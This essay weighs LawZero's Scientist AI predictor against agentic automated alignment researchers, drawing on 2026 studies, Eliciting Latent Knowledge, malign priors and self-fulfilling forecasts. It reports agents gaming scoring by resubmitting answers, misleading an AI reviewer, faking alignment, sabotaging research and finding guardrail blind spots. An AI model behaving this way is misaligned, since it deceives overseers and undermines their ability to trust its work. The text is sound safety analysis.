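The case for a small R_shell is that a random error in a high-dimensional space is unlikely to be concentrated in a few dimensions. Suppose a Predictor can be wrong in 10,000 independent ways, and only 100 of these affect a particular harm. If its total squared error is fixed and points in a random direction, on average 1 per cent of the error falls on those 100. For this idealised case, a formula in the appendix implies that the chance of at least 10 per cent falling there is below 10⁻³¹³. One could ask a real Predictor far more than 10,000 questions, which makes the effect stronger.

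Bengio and colleagues illustrate the idea with a Predictor acting as guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. The harm is serious damage to many users who were healthy at first, and it requires the chatbot to influence them gradually over a long period. They take 100 users with 100 critical turns of conversation each, so the guardrail must wrongly approve 10,000 messages. If one Predictor in 100 makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all of them is

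0.01¹⁰·⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰·⁰⁰⁰,

that is, one divided by a 1 followed by twenty thousand zeros. They stress that the error rate is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence.

A single shared cause of error would invalidate this figure. Suppose one Predictor in a million has never learned to recognise a user's growing dependence as harmful, and so approves all 10,000 messages. The share of Predictors that fail on every message is then at least one in a million. The error rate on any single message rises only from 1 per cent to about 1.0001 per cent, so measuring errors one at a time would not reveal the problem.

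It is normal for errors in a neural network to share a cause, because one set of weights answers every question. Networks generalise because what they learn from one conversation affects their judgement of others. Bengio and colleagues accept that a systematic misreading of this kind could make a Predictor dangerous, and that their exponential argument can fail if harmful errors lie in the directions where networks vary most easily. The theorem still holds, because R_shell counts Predictors whatever the cause of their errors. But its value then depends on how often networks have such blind spots, which can't be determined by counting the errors that a harm requires.

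### What the bound means for advice on agents

Advice on agent design may go wrong after far fewer errors. If a laboratory asks whether a training recipe is safe and acts on the answer, one wrong answer is enough for it to build a dangerous agent. At the same illustrative error rate, one Predictor in 100 would approve the recipe by mistake. Since the harm wouldn't require a long series of errors, there would be no further probabilities to multiply together to make that risk small.

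The safety argument is meant for harms that need many errors or very large ones, and a confident approval might count as very large. The Predictor would be badly wrong if it gave a recipe a 0.99 chance of being safe when the posterior gives it 0.5. But it could make this error and still have an excellent overall training loss. Bengio and colleagues require the loss to give safety-relevant questions a minimum weight. If that weight is 1 per cent, spread evenly over a million questions, the question about this recipe has a weight of one in a hundred million.

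A laboratory could recover part of the argument by asking many separate questions about the recipe, the code and the tests it plans to run. It could also keep the Predictor as a guardrail over the finished agent, so that serious harm would require a long series of further misjudgements. Both measures help most when the errors have different causes. If the Predictor were wrong about how deception arises in trained agents, it would probably get many of these questions wrong for that same reason.

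LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement of the June paper, states that the argument addresses the risk of the Predictor developing hidden goals. The argument does not by itself cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes or larger agentic systems built on the Predictor. Honest mistakes are likely to be common in alignment research, because evidence about new kinds of agent is thin. The guardrail offers little protection against them, because if the Predictor wrongly rates a recipe as safe, it will also predict little harm from telling the laboratory so.

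The theorem defines danger by the posterior rather than the truth, so some honest mistakes would not count as errors. Suppose the data and the prior give a recipe a 0.02 chance of producing a deceptive agent, and it produces one. A Predictor that answered 0.02 did exactly what it was trained to do. This could easily happen with agents more capable than any that came before. Bengio and colleagues require that the same causal mechanisms govern future events and the past events in the data, which is a natural assumption in physics. But if agents begin to deceive only when they can get away with it, records of weaker agents may contain very little evidence of the mechanism that leads to deception.

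This also qualifies LawZero's claim that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. Bringing the Predictor closer to the posterior leaves less room for coordinated deception, but it does not correct a misleading posterior.

The remaining limit is that Bengio and colleagues assume nothing dangerous happens by default when the system withholds an answer. They say that other situations need separate analysis, and alignment research is often one of them. A laboratory under competitive pressure may build the agent whether or not it gets an answer, so the risk without an answer might already be 30 per cent. The last row of the table then applies, and the guardrail could release a mistaken approval that raises the risk to 40 per cent.

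### Trying to refute the assumption

Bengio and colleagues propose a way to test their claim that dangerous Predictors are rare. Researchers would train many Predictors from independent random starts, sort them by loss, and search for dangerous ones within narrow bands of loss, especially the bands where training tends to end up. Finding many dangerous Predictors in one band would refute the claim that R_shell is small.

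Finding none would prove much less. If 1,000 independently trained Predictors included no dangerous one, the result would rule out only rates above about 0.3 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. Ruling out a rate of one in a million would take about three million Predictors, none of them dangerous. These figures also assume that the testers can recognise a dangerous Predictor. Recognising one is difficult because the definition of danger refers to a posterior that nobody can compute exactly.

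Sampling random networks is no easier, because almost all of them have a high loss and so give no information about the low-loss bands where a useful Predictor would be. Bengio and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from statistical physics that estimate how many states a system has at each energy level, treating loss as energy. They also suggest stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a training method that adds random noise so that training passes through many solutions instead of settling on one. They say that such probes cannot certify the claim on their own, and that certification would need either a structural argument about why dangerous Predictors are rare or properly calibrated samples from each band. Few laboratories could afford hundreds of training runs except with small models, which may not have the same blind spots as a model capable enough to advise on superintelligent agents.

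## The case for using agentic AI researchers instead

Training hundreds of Predictors and searching them for dangerous ones would take a lot of work, and a predictor could do very little of it. Someone has to write the code, start the training runs, fix them when they crash and work out what to try next. This is the main argument for automated alignment researchers, which are AI agents that do all of these things. Their advocates add that such agents already exist, and that people can check research more easily than produce it.

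The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) that learning to build superintelligence safely may take a huge amount of difficult work. He expects that if AI agents speed up research on making AI more capable, while alignment still depends on a small number of people, those people will probably run out of time. He thinks a long global pause would be hard to achieve, so he puts much of his hope in agents that can do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts.

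He calls such a system an "alignment MVP", for minimum viable product, and compares two routes to an aligned superintelligence. People can work out the whole design themselves, or they can first build an alignment MVP and then use it. The MVP is no harder to build than the superintelligence, so if people can complete the first route, they can also complete the second. They might also be able to build the MVP without being able to design a superintelligence themselves. People could go on supervising the research while using an MVP. Carlsmith thinks the plan has a real chance of working, but he also finds it plausible that it will fail because people can't evaluate the research, because the agents sabotage it, or because laboratories give it too little time and money.

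### From Superalignment to the plans of 2026

The idea of an alignment MVP comes from a 2022 essay by Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI at the time. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability. Both men left in 2024 and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike moved to Anthropic, where he co-wrote one of the 2026 studies described below.

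In 2023 OpenAI planned to build an agent for alignment research, but it now plans to build one for AI research in general. *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It expects the same system to work on alignment, but the system will help with safety only to the extent that OpenAI assigns it to safety work.

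By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour, though this doesn't measure how much they achieved. On tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful cases. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning.

OpenAI also said it does not yet know how to get safely to AI that fully automates its own improvement. That same weekend, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

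### Research with a score to improve

The best results for automated researchers come from problems where a program can grade the answer. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) introduced one such study in April, asking whether models that already help to build their successors could give alignment research the same boost. The study itself, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, concerns a small-scale version of people supervising an AI smarter than themselves. A weak model labels the training data for a stronger one, and the researcher's task is to get the stronger model to perform as well as if the labels had all been correct. The score is

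performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

If the weak teacher is right 60 per cent of the time, and the strong model would reach 80 per cent with correct labels, a student that reaches 75 per cent recovers 0.75 of the gap. (These percentages are only for illustration.)

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 0.97 within five days, using a total of 800 hours of agent time at a cost of about $18,000. The agents shared their findings and code, and they improved faster when each began with a different research direction.

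The 0.97 probably overstates what the agents discovered, because they could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked and so were partly fitting their methods to the test. When Wen and colleagues applied two of the methods to mathematics and coding data, one worked on both and the other only on mathematics. They also tried a leading method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, but the gain of half a percentage point was too small to distinguish from noise.

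Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) later tested agents on a wider range of problems in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They gave agents ten faults to correct in small open models, including deception, sycophancy, power-seeking and vulnerability to jailbreaks. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, propose a training method, write it up, train the model for about half an hour and receive a score. The score was the geometric mean of the shares of possible improvement achieved on three to five benchmarks, so a method that achieved nothing on one benchmark scored zero. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

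For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger and almost always reduced the fault in longer simulated conversations.

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and had each published on at least one of the faults. Each person had up to eight hours to devise a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten faults, and the best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. For deception, the agents achieved 85 per cent of the possible improvement and the people 20 per cent, according to Anthropic's summary of the study.

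The comparison favours the agents, because they could revise their plans after every score, while the people submitted theirs without seeing any results. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 scored methods, so it is subject to the optimizer's curse, the tendency of the best-scoring option to be worse than its score. Chen and colleagues accept both points and do not treat the comparison as a direct contest. They think the result shows that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine. They first published the study as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably", limits the claim to well-characterised failures, and describes the evidence better.

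In a separate test, Chen and colleagues used a slightly weaker model to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. The best resulting model, trained on only about 2,400 examples, scored 65 per cent on an automated audit of the ten faults, against 72 per cent for the released model. This is close to the laboratories' eventual goal of having one generation of AI help align the next. However, the audit covers only faults that people already know how to look for.

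### Research without a score

Much alignment research has no score to improve, so a researcher has to decide which question matters, what would count as an answer and when to give up on an idea. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on this kind of work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* Without showing them the papers, they asked agents to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control those personas. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results.

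They rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the persona paper scored 2 and the tabular-data paper scored 1. The agents did all the engineering without help, except for one bug in the software that ran them. They debugged remote machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished documents. Nine of the eleven project members who made a forecast about this had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

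The agents' main weakness was judgement. They started with sensible hypotheses, similar to those in the original papers, then dropped them after small, weak tests. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. An AI reviewer never accepted a draft and identified many of the problems human experts later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but did not change their approach.

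Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers had already answered the same questions in their own way and knew that an AI had written the work. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. They plan further tests with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. Agents may improve quickly on this kind of task, but their successes on graded problems are not evidence that they already have.

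### Is checking easier than producing?

The plan to rely on automated researchers assumes that people can recognise good research even when they could not have produced it. Wen and colleagues offer some support for this, saying that they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than they would have spent inventing them.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who writes on the forum LessWrong, has argued since 2022 that checking work is not, in general, easier than producing it. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no method can determine for every program whether it will stop. Writing a short, simple program without a back door is also far easier than proving that a stranger's long program has none. Wentworth compares automated alignment research to outsourcing, where a client who doesn't understand a problem can't tell good work from bad,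 and hiring more contractors doesn't help.

These examples suggest that the difficulty of checking work depends partly on how it is presented. A laboratory can insist on work that is easy to check. Chen and colleagues required each agent to describe its method in a short paper before seeing any results, and a second AI rejected the method if the code didn't match the description. This prevents an agent from inventing a justification afterwards. But these rules can't make a method simple if only complicated methods work, and Wen and colleagues expect ideas that are hard to verify to appear eventually.

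Carlsmith agrees that evaluation could be a serious obstacle, but thinks that it varies by type of research. He distinguishes three:

- "Number go up" research, where the main question is whether a measurement improved.
- "Normal science", where people judge whether experiments were well designed and whether a hypothesis fits the data.
- "Conceptual research", such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, where people mostly have to think about the arguments because experiments and proofs settle little.

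Humanity has a good record of judging normal science but a much weaker record with conceptual research. Carlsmith would therefore automate the empirical parts of alignment research first, then use the results to develop better ways of evaluating the rest. Agents could, for example, test whether AI debates help people judge difficult claims, or look for signs of deception inside a model.

He also points out that people can evaluate how a piece of work was produced as well as the work itself. Someone who can't follow a string theory textbook can still consider its authors' reputation. This matters for the objection that, if people could solve alignment alone, they must be able to recognise a solution. They may recognise one from a colleague partly because they have good reason to think the colleague is trying to get it right. They have less reason to assume this about an AI, so they would have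 to examine its work more closely.

The 2026 evidence covers only part of his list. The two studies that found large gains involve "number go up" research, and the agents in Kirgis's study failed at normal science. Neither result shows whether people could judge an agent's conceptual work.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute think the problem is worse than Carlsmith's account implies. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, they argue that automated research could lead people to release a dangerous system even if no agent intends any harm. Training rewards agents for work that human judges approve of, so the mistakes that remain are likely to be those that judges miss. Agents also make mistakes that people don't expect. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it was being tested.

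Their other main concern is how to combine many results into a single judgement about safety. Suppose ten papers each halve the odds that a new agent is secretly pursuing its own goals, starting from even odds. If the papers are independent, the probability falls to about 0.1 per cent. Now suppose that all ten rely on the same theory of how agents behave, and that there is a 10 per cent chance that this theory is wrong and the papers show nothing. The probability is then

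0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.05,

or about 5 per cent, fifty times higher. (The numbers are invented, but Bowkis and colleagues give a similar example in words.) Every one of the papers could be sound on its own terms. Agents that share the same weights and training data are especially likely to share an assumption like this, and they can write papers much faster than people can read them.

Other sciences correct such errors by trying again, but Bowkis et al. and Carlsmith agree that alignment researchers may not be able to do so. A failed attempt to make a model more capable wastes money, while wrongly judging a model safe could lead to its release. Wentworth's objection is therefore strongest for the final and most important decision, whether a system is safe, and weaker for the thousands of smaller tasks that come before it.

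### Whether to trust the researchers

Bengio's objection applies even when people can judge honest work well. In his 80,000 Hours interview with Rob Wiblin, he asked AI companies not to let an untrusted system design the next generation. The most advanced models can often tell when they are being tested, so an AI that seems honest may only be pretending. He wants companies to set a very high standard of evidence before they let an AI design its successor. Wiblin thought it more likely that companies would have the AI monitor itself and be reassured when it reported no problems.

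Some of the 2026 results support Bengio. In the study by Wen and colleagues, agents found that they could change one answer, resubmit and see from the score whether the new answer was correct. They used this to get the right answers to the questions they were least sure of. The researchers had not predicted this or the other forms of cheating they found. In the study by Chen and colleagues, an AI monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. Most of these agents had only resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score, but eight had tried to mislead the AI that reviewed their proposals.

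The 2.4 per cent counts only the cheating that the monitor caught. Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that did the research, confirmed the cases. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from confirmed cheating. They accept, though, that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent might manipulate the evaluation itself.

In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), Bengio expects deception by AI agents to get worse. Reinforcement learning makes a system search for actions that earn rewards, and larger systems trained for longer are better at this search. A more capable system is therefore more likely to discover how to earn a reward by deceiving the people who check its work, if that is possible.

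Supporters of automated research can reply that a predictor doesn't carry out the research. Chen and colleagues' agents tried 1,601 methods, which would have taken one person more than six years at one working day per method. A predictor could have estimated which methods would work, but it could not have written or run any of them. AI companies are already using agents to make AI more capable, so keeping agents out of alignment research would slow down only the safety work.

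They can also question whether the agents need to be trustworthy. Carlsmith describes three ways people might avoid sabotage: the danger may not arise in the systems they want to use, they may be able to detect and prevent it, or they may be able to get good research from an AI that would like to sabotage it. He finds the last of these quite frightening, because it would depend on people's ability to judge the work. Spotting bad research would also not be enough, since a hostile agent could hold back its best ideas.

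The argument about labour is strong where agents have a clear target and people can check the result on data the agents have never seen. It has little bearing on who should decide whether a new system is safe, because that decision takes judgement more than labour. Bengio's warning is most serious in that decision, and in cases where agents write so much of a new system that nobody can review it. Using an agent to test a thousand ways of reducing sycophancy in a small model requires much less trust.

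### Agents that propose and a predictor that judges

A laboratory could combine the two approaches. Agents would do the research, and a predictor would estimate which of their ideas are likely to work and whether their conclusions are true.

Bengio already proposes using a predictor as a guardrail over existing agents in the near future. In a research laboratory, it could stop an agent from running harmful code, changing a shared dataset or sending a file outside the laboratory. This would limit the damage an agent could do while working, but wouldn't show whether its research was any good.

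Chen and colleagues suggest choosing experiments by training a forecaster to predict whether a method will work before anyone runs it. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each test took about half an hour, but some dangerous behaviour may appear only after an agent has worked for days, which makes each test slow and expensive. Suppose agents propose 100 methods, five of which would work, and the laboratory can test only 20. If it chose at random, it would find one working method on average. If the forecaster ranked four of the five in the top 20, the laboratory would find four. An ordinary model trained on past results could serve as the forecaster, so a Scientist AI isn't required.

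Mistakes at this stage do fairly little harm. A bad forecast may lead the laboratory to waste a test or miss a good idea, but the laboratory still runs the experiments. Judging an agent's final claim, such as "this system will not deceive its operators", is much harder, because there may be no safe experiment to correct a wrong prediction. Bowkis and colleagues consider training a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it would learn to judge honesty in general. They warn that its judgments would be only as reliable as those tests.

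The combination also needs a person or readable code to act on the predictor's answers. In Kirgis's study, the AI reviewer gave the agents plenty of justified criticism, but they mostly changed their wording instead of fixing the problems. A predictor that gave their main claim a probability of 0.1 might have had no more effect if the agents were free to carry on, so the laboratory would have to stop or redirect the project itself. It would also have to test whether the predictor can tell good work from bad. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't establish this for their AI reviewer, because both papers were poor and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

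The predictor should also make different mistakes from the agents. If LawZero starts by retraining an existing language model, the predictor may share some blind spots with agents built from similar models. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that an agent much more capable than its guardrail could find the cases that the guardrail gets wrong, much as people find prompts that defeat a chatbot's safety training. If a laboratory used the predictor's approval as a training reward for its agents, it would teach them to look for those cases.

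## The case that a powerful predictor may still mislead

A laboratory can let a predictor judge its agents' work only if the predictor's answers are sound. Several researchers argue that a very capable predictor could give misleading answers even if nobody trained it to deceive. Most of their arguments predate Scientist AI, and Bengio and colleagues reply to several in their 2026 paper.

### The diamond in the vault

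*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), an Alignment Research Center report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, describes the best-known problem with powerful predictors. In its example, an AI operates the machinery of a vault that holds a diamond, with the help of a predictor that forecasts what the security camera will show. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and props a photograph of it in front of the camera. A good enough predictor would forecast the camera's picture correctly, and would probably need some internal representation of the theft to do so. But the owners would see only the picture, which still shows a diamond.

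The owners therefore want a second system, a "reporter", that reads the predictor's internal state and answers the question "Is the diamond in the vault?" They train it on cases where they think they know the answer. Two kinds of reporter would do well in this training. A direct translator gives the answer that the predictor's internal state supports, while a human simulator gives the answer that a person watching the camera would believe. They disagree only when the camera picture misleads the owners, who then mislabel the case. If the owners label 1,000 cases and are fooled in 10, the direct translator matches 990 labels and the human simulator matches all 1,000, so training favours the human simulator.

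In alignment research, an agent's transcripts and test results serve the same role as the camera. A system that has learned to report what a well-informed researcher would conclude will be right about weak agents but will give false reassurance about an agent that can fool researchers.

Bengio designed Scientist AI partly to address this problem. As Wiblin summarises it, current language models may represent the truth internally but reply as some persona would, and LawZero wants people to be able to ask for the model's own estimate. Bengio and colleagues do this by removing the human labels. They treat "The owner said that the diamond was there" and "The diamond is in the vault" as separate statements, and the Predictor estimates the probability of the second from how well it explains all the data, including the owner's remark.

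This removes the pressure to agree with the owners. The data also contain many deceptions that people later discovered, such as forgeries that museums found in their collections. "The painting is a forgery" helps to explain such a discovery, while "the curators believe it is genuine" does not. The difficulty returns with deceptions that nobody ever uncovers, because "the diamond is in the vault" and "nobody will ever find the diamond missing" fit almost every record equally well. Rewording or translating the statements, as LawZero proposes, would not separate the two meanings, because it preserves both. An undiscovered theft would separate them, but by definition no record identifies one.

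Bengio and colleagues expect a hidden alternative meaning to lose out because it would take longer to describe and compress the data worse. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) gives some reason to doubt this. Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems, each shown once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Each model's score was the probability it gave to the correct solution, as a share of the total it gave to that solution and every error the problem generator could have produced. A model that merely copied the frequencies in its data would score 50 per cent.

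When the errors were random, the model with 86 million parameters scored 59 per cent. When the errors for each type of problem followed one consistent false rule, models of all four sizes scored between 43.5 and 48.8 per cent. Krestnikov attributes the scores below 50 to the false solutions being slightly shorter, and concludes that the models had no preference either way. The correct solutions did beat one other false rule, however, with a score of 55.6 per cent in the largest model. Two experiments designed to show that compression causes the preference for correct answers failed to show it.

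These models were tiny and their data had no source labels, so the study doesn't test LawZero's method. But it suggests that training may not filter out consistent errors, such as a mistaken theory of how agents behave that is repeated throughout the research literature.

LawZero also relies on the Explainer, which must put its reasons into statements whose probabilities feed into the answer. Bengio and colleagues argue that a chain of such statements can't be plausible at every step and still reach a harmful conclusion without raising the training loss. But small errors can add up along a chain. Suppose a training recipe is safe exactly when four statements are all true, and the evidence supports a probability of 0.9 for each, given the ones before it. The recipe is then safe with probability 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. If the Predictor gives each statement 0.97 instead, the result is about 0.89.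 Each step looks reasonable, and a consistency check would find nothing wrong because the steps agree exactly with the conclusion. Training can correct the four probabilities only through other data that bear on them, and such data may be scarce for a new kind of agent.

Bengio and colleagues accept that they have not fully solved the problem. The Predictor could encode beliefs that no sentence expresses, so the Explainer would never reveal them. For example, the Predictor might respond internally to an unnamed pattern in an agent's behaviour but omit it from its answer about whether the agent is deceptive.

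Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, argues that a partial solution is enough for safety, because people can refuse any action whose harm the system is unsure about. This works well if the system is unsure in the right cases. But a Predictor that had learned the "nobody will ever find out" meaning would be wrongly confident that a well-hidden deception was harmless.

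### Hostile theories in the prior

A predictor that reports its posterior perfectly can still mislead if the posterior is wrong. In a 2016 blog post, Christiano argued that a prior that favours simple theories might give a lot of weight to theories run by strategic agents. The prior he considered is over computer programs, and each extra bit of length halves a program's probability.

Some short programs compute whole universes, and intelligent life might evolve in a few of them. These beings might work out that people elsewhere make decisions using a prior of this kind. They could then make some output of their universe match the records those people have collected, so that their program looks like a good theory. Once people relied on it, they could change the output to influence an important decision. Such a program could be surprisingly short. The ordinary theory has to specify both our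 physics and which tiny part of our universe the records come from. The hostile program only has to specify a universe with intelligent life and where to read its output, because its inhabitants choose which records to imitate.

LawZero's theories are also programs, and its prior also favours short ones, so the argument carries over. The natural reply is that a hostile theory needs extra machinery and pays for it in length. In general,

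posterior odds of the hostile theory = 2^(−extra bits) × (probability it gave the data ÷ probability the ordinary theory gave the data).

Ten extra bits make the first factor 1/1,024. If both theories predicted the data equally well, the hostile one would have about 0.1 per cent of the probability and could move any answer by at most 0.1 percentage points.

The reply works only if the hostile theory is the ordinary theory with something added. Christiano's hostile program is a different program, and it might be shorter. If it were ten bits shorter, it would be 1,024 times as probable. Even if each hostile program is ten bits longer, 1,024 of them together are as probable as the ordinary theory. A hostile theory could also make up for ten extra bits by predicting the data better. Over ten million records, an advantage of a millionth of a bit per record would be enough.

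Bengio and colleagues add that if a hostile explanation came to dominate the posterior, people could discover it by asking the Predictor how it explains the data. They also say that a posterior containing a malicious agent would predict the harm that agent causes, so the guardrail would withhold more answers. Both points hold when the hostile agent is part of the world the theory describes, such as a spy in the laboratory. But if hostile agents run the theory and decide what it predicts, they would make it predict no harm and offer an innocent explanation.

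LawZero's requirement that past and future events share the same mechanisms offers some protection because it rules out a theory that behaves normally until a set date and then changes. But a single mechanism could still include a condition that no past event has met.

The literal version of this danger seems remote because no neural network could simulate a universe full of scheming inhabitants. But that reassurance depends on computing power being limited, and LawZero argues that more computing power makes the Predictor safer by bringing it closer to the posterior. If the posterior itself contains the problem, more computing power would make the Predictor less safe.

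Suppose an agent has behaved well in every test. One theory holds that it is honest, and another that it is faking until its release. Both predict the same test results, so their relative probability depends only on the prior, which halves a theory's probability for each extra bit needed to describe it. If the faking theory is ten bits longer, its probability is about 0.1 per cent. If it is three bits longer, its probability is about 11 per cent. A laboratory might release the agent in the first case but not in the second, and the test results cannot determine which figure is right. The Predictor would be honest and the guardrail would take the risk into account, but the estimate of that risk would come from an assumption about how long it takes to describe scheming.

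### Forecasts that make themselves true

In LawZero's example, a footballer throws the game because he wants his forecast to be right. A predictor with no such wish can still face a question that has two correct answers. Suppose someone asks whether two leading laboratories will skip safety tests to release their next agents first. If the published forecast is below 0.5, the laboratories trust each other and the chance that they skip the tests is 0.1. If it is 0.5 or higher, both hurry and the chance is 0.95. Forecasts of 0.1 and 0.95 would therefore both be correct.

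Bengio and colleagues call a forecast consistent if it is still right after taking account of its own publication:

q = probability of the event, given that the system publishes q.

Both 0.1 and 0.95 satisfy this. A forecast of 0.6 does not, because publishing it would raise the chance to 0.95. The state of the world before the forecast doesn't determine whether 0.1 or 0.95 is correct, so the choice between them has to be made some other way.

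LawZero replies that the scaffold chooses the forecast, not the Predictor. The Predictor estimates what would happen after each possible forecast, and each estimate has a single correct value under the posterior. The scaffold then applies a rule that people can read and audit, such as preferring the forecast with the lower probability of harm. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest a rule that ignores consequences, such as picking the forecast that commits least about the future. The table compares these rules with a third, which a predictor rewarded for accuracy would in effect follow. In the table, "commits least" means closest to 0.5, and the last column lowers the higher forecast from 0.95 to 0.8.

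| Rule for choosing the forecast | Choice between 0.1 and 0.95 | Choice between 0.1 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest expected squared error | 0.95 | 0.1 |
| Commits least about the future | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Lowest probability that the laboratories skip tests | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A consistent forecast q has an expected squared error of q(1 − q), which is 0.09 for q = 0.1, 0.0475 for q = 0.95 and 0.16 for q = 0.8. A system that sought accuracy would therefore start the race in the first case, because a near-certain race is easier to predict. A system that ignored consequences would not be reliably better, since it would start the race in the second case. Only the rule that considers harm avoids the race in both cases, and it requires people to decide in advance what counts as harm.

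A question may also have no consistent answer, because publishing a forecast can change the outcome. Suppose a laboratory asks whether a recipe will produce a deceptive agent. If the forecast is below 0.3, the laboratory goes ahead and the chance of deception is 0.6. If the forecast is 0.3 or higher, it takes precautions that cut the chance to 0.05. Any forecast is therefore wrong once published. Bengio and colleagues would have the scaffold publish the forecast that comes closest to being consistent, which here is 0.3, six times the true risk of 0.05. That forecast would make the laboratory safer by prompting precautions, but the laboratory would be mistaken to read it as an estimate of the risk it faces.

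Most alignment questions can easily be asked in a way that avoids this problem. The laboratory can ask how likely deception is if it uses the recipe without precautions, and separately how likely it is with them. Neither answer depends on how the laboratory reacts. The problem remains for forecasts about people's reactions, including whether laboratories will race. For these, a scaffold could at least include a warning that it chose between two consistent answers.

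Pressure to make forecasts come true could also return from outside the training process. LawZero forbids developers from choosing between versions of the Predictor based on their track records in deployment. But if customers choose between competing predictors based on their track records, they will tend to pick the ones whose forecasts push events towards predictable outcomes.

### Optimizers inside the predictor

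LawZero's training does not reward pursuing goals, but a network may acquire one anyway. It may develop an inner optimizer, a process that searches for ways to achieve an aim of its own, which may differ from the aim of the training. Hubinger and colleagues described this danger in 2019. The usual comparison is to evolution, which selected for reproduction but produced people who want many other things.

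A LessWrong post titled *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* applies the worry to predictors. A consequentialist here is a system that chooses actions by their expected results. One commenter objected that the post's examples assume an advanced agent trapped in a box and told to make predictions. Developers make predictors by fitting a model to past observations and extrapolating. The reply was that the fitting would itself tend to select a consequentialist, because such a system is more general than a collection of rules of thumb.

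This is a good reason to expect a strong predictor to be able to plan, but a weaker reason to expect it to have preferences about the world. A program that predicts a grandmaster's moves has to search for good moves, but caring whether the grandmaster wins would not improve its predictions, and it might not worsen them either. If a network with a hidden goal answers just as accurately throughout training as a network without one, both have the same loss, so we can't tell them apart from the loss alone.

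Bengio and colleagues reply that the source of the errors doesn't matter. They argue that an inner optimizer could cause serious harm only by sustaining a coordinated pattern of wrong answers, and that such patterns are very rare among networks with any given loss. The Predictor also keeps no memory from one query to the next, which makes it harder to carry out a long plan. Fornasiere and colleagues add that hidden preferences would be easier to discover because the system has to give explicit causal reasons.

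The lack of memory gives only limited protection. The same weights answer every query, so a network with a hidden goal could work out the same plan each time. One goal could produce thousands of coordinated errors, just as one blind spot could. The risk therefore depends on whether training for accurate prediction also tends to produce planners with goals of their own. Theorem 5.26 does not settle this, because it assumes a limit on how far training can favour dangerous Predictors.

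### Predicting an agent or running one

To predict what a scheming agent will do next, a predictor has to work out what a good schemer would do. It could simulate all of the agent's computations, but this would usually take too much compute. It takes less to infer the agent's goal and plan how to achieve it. The predictor would then be doing the agent's planning, and some sceptics conclude that predicting an agent in enough detail amounts to running one.

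LawZero responds that predicting a deceptive act is not choosing to deceive, but the risk depends heavily on what the system outputs. If a predictor writes text, its prediction of a manipulative message is itself a manipulative message. A probability carries far less information. At 8 bits each, 1,000 answers carry at most 8,000 bits, about as much as 1,000 typed characters. A simulated agent could hardly smuggle out a program that way, although wrongly approving a dangerous design takes only one bit. Researchers who read the Explainer's statements as reasons would be reading ordinary sentences from the less trusted half of the system.

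Fornasiere and colleagues think a public version of Scientist AI might be safe if users could ask only for facts and could not ask about the behaviour of agents. The ban on questions about agents would deal with much of this problem. But it would also block most of the questions alignment researchers want to ask, so they would need a version without it.

### Honest answers that lead people astray

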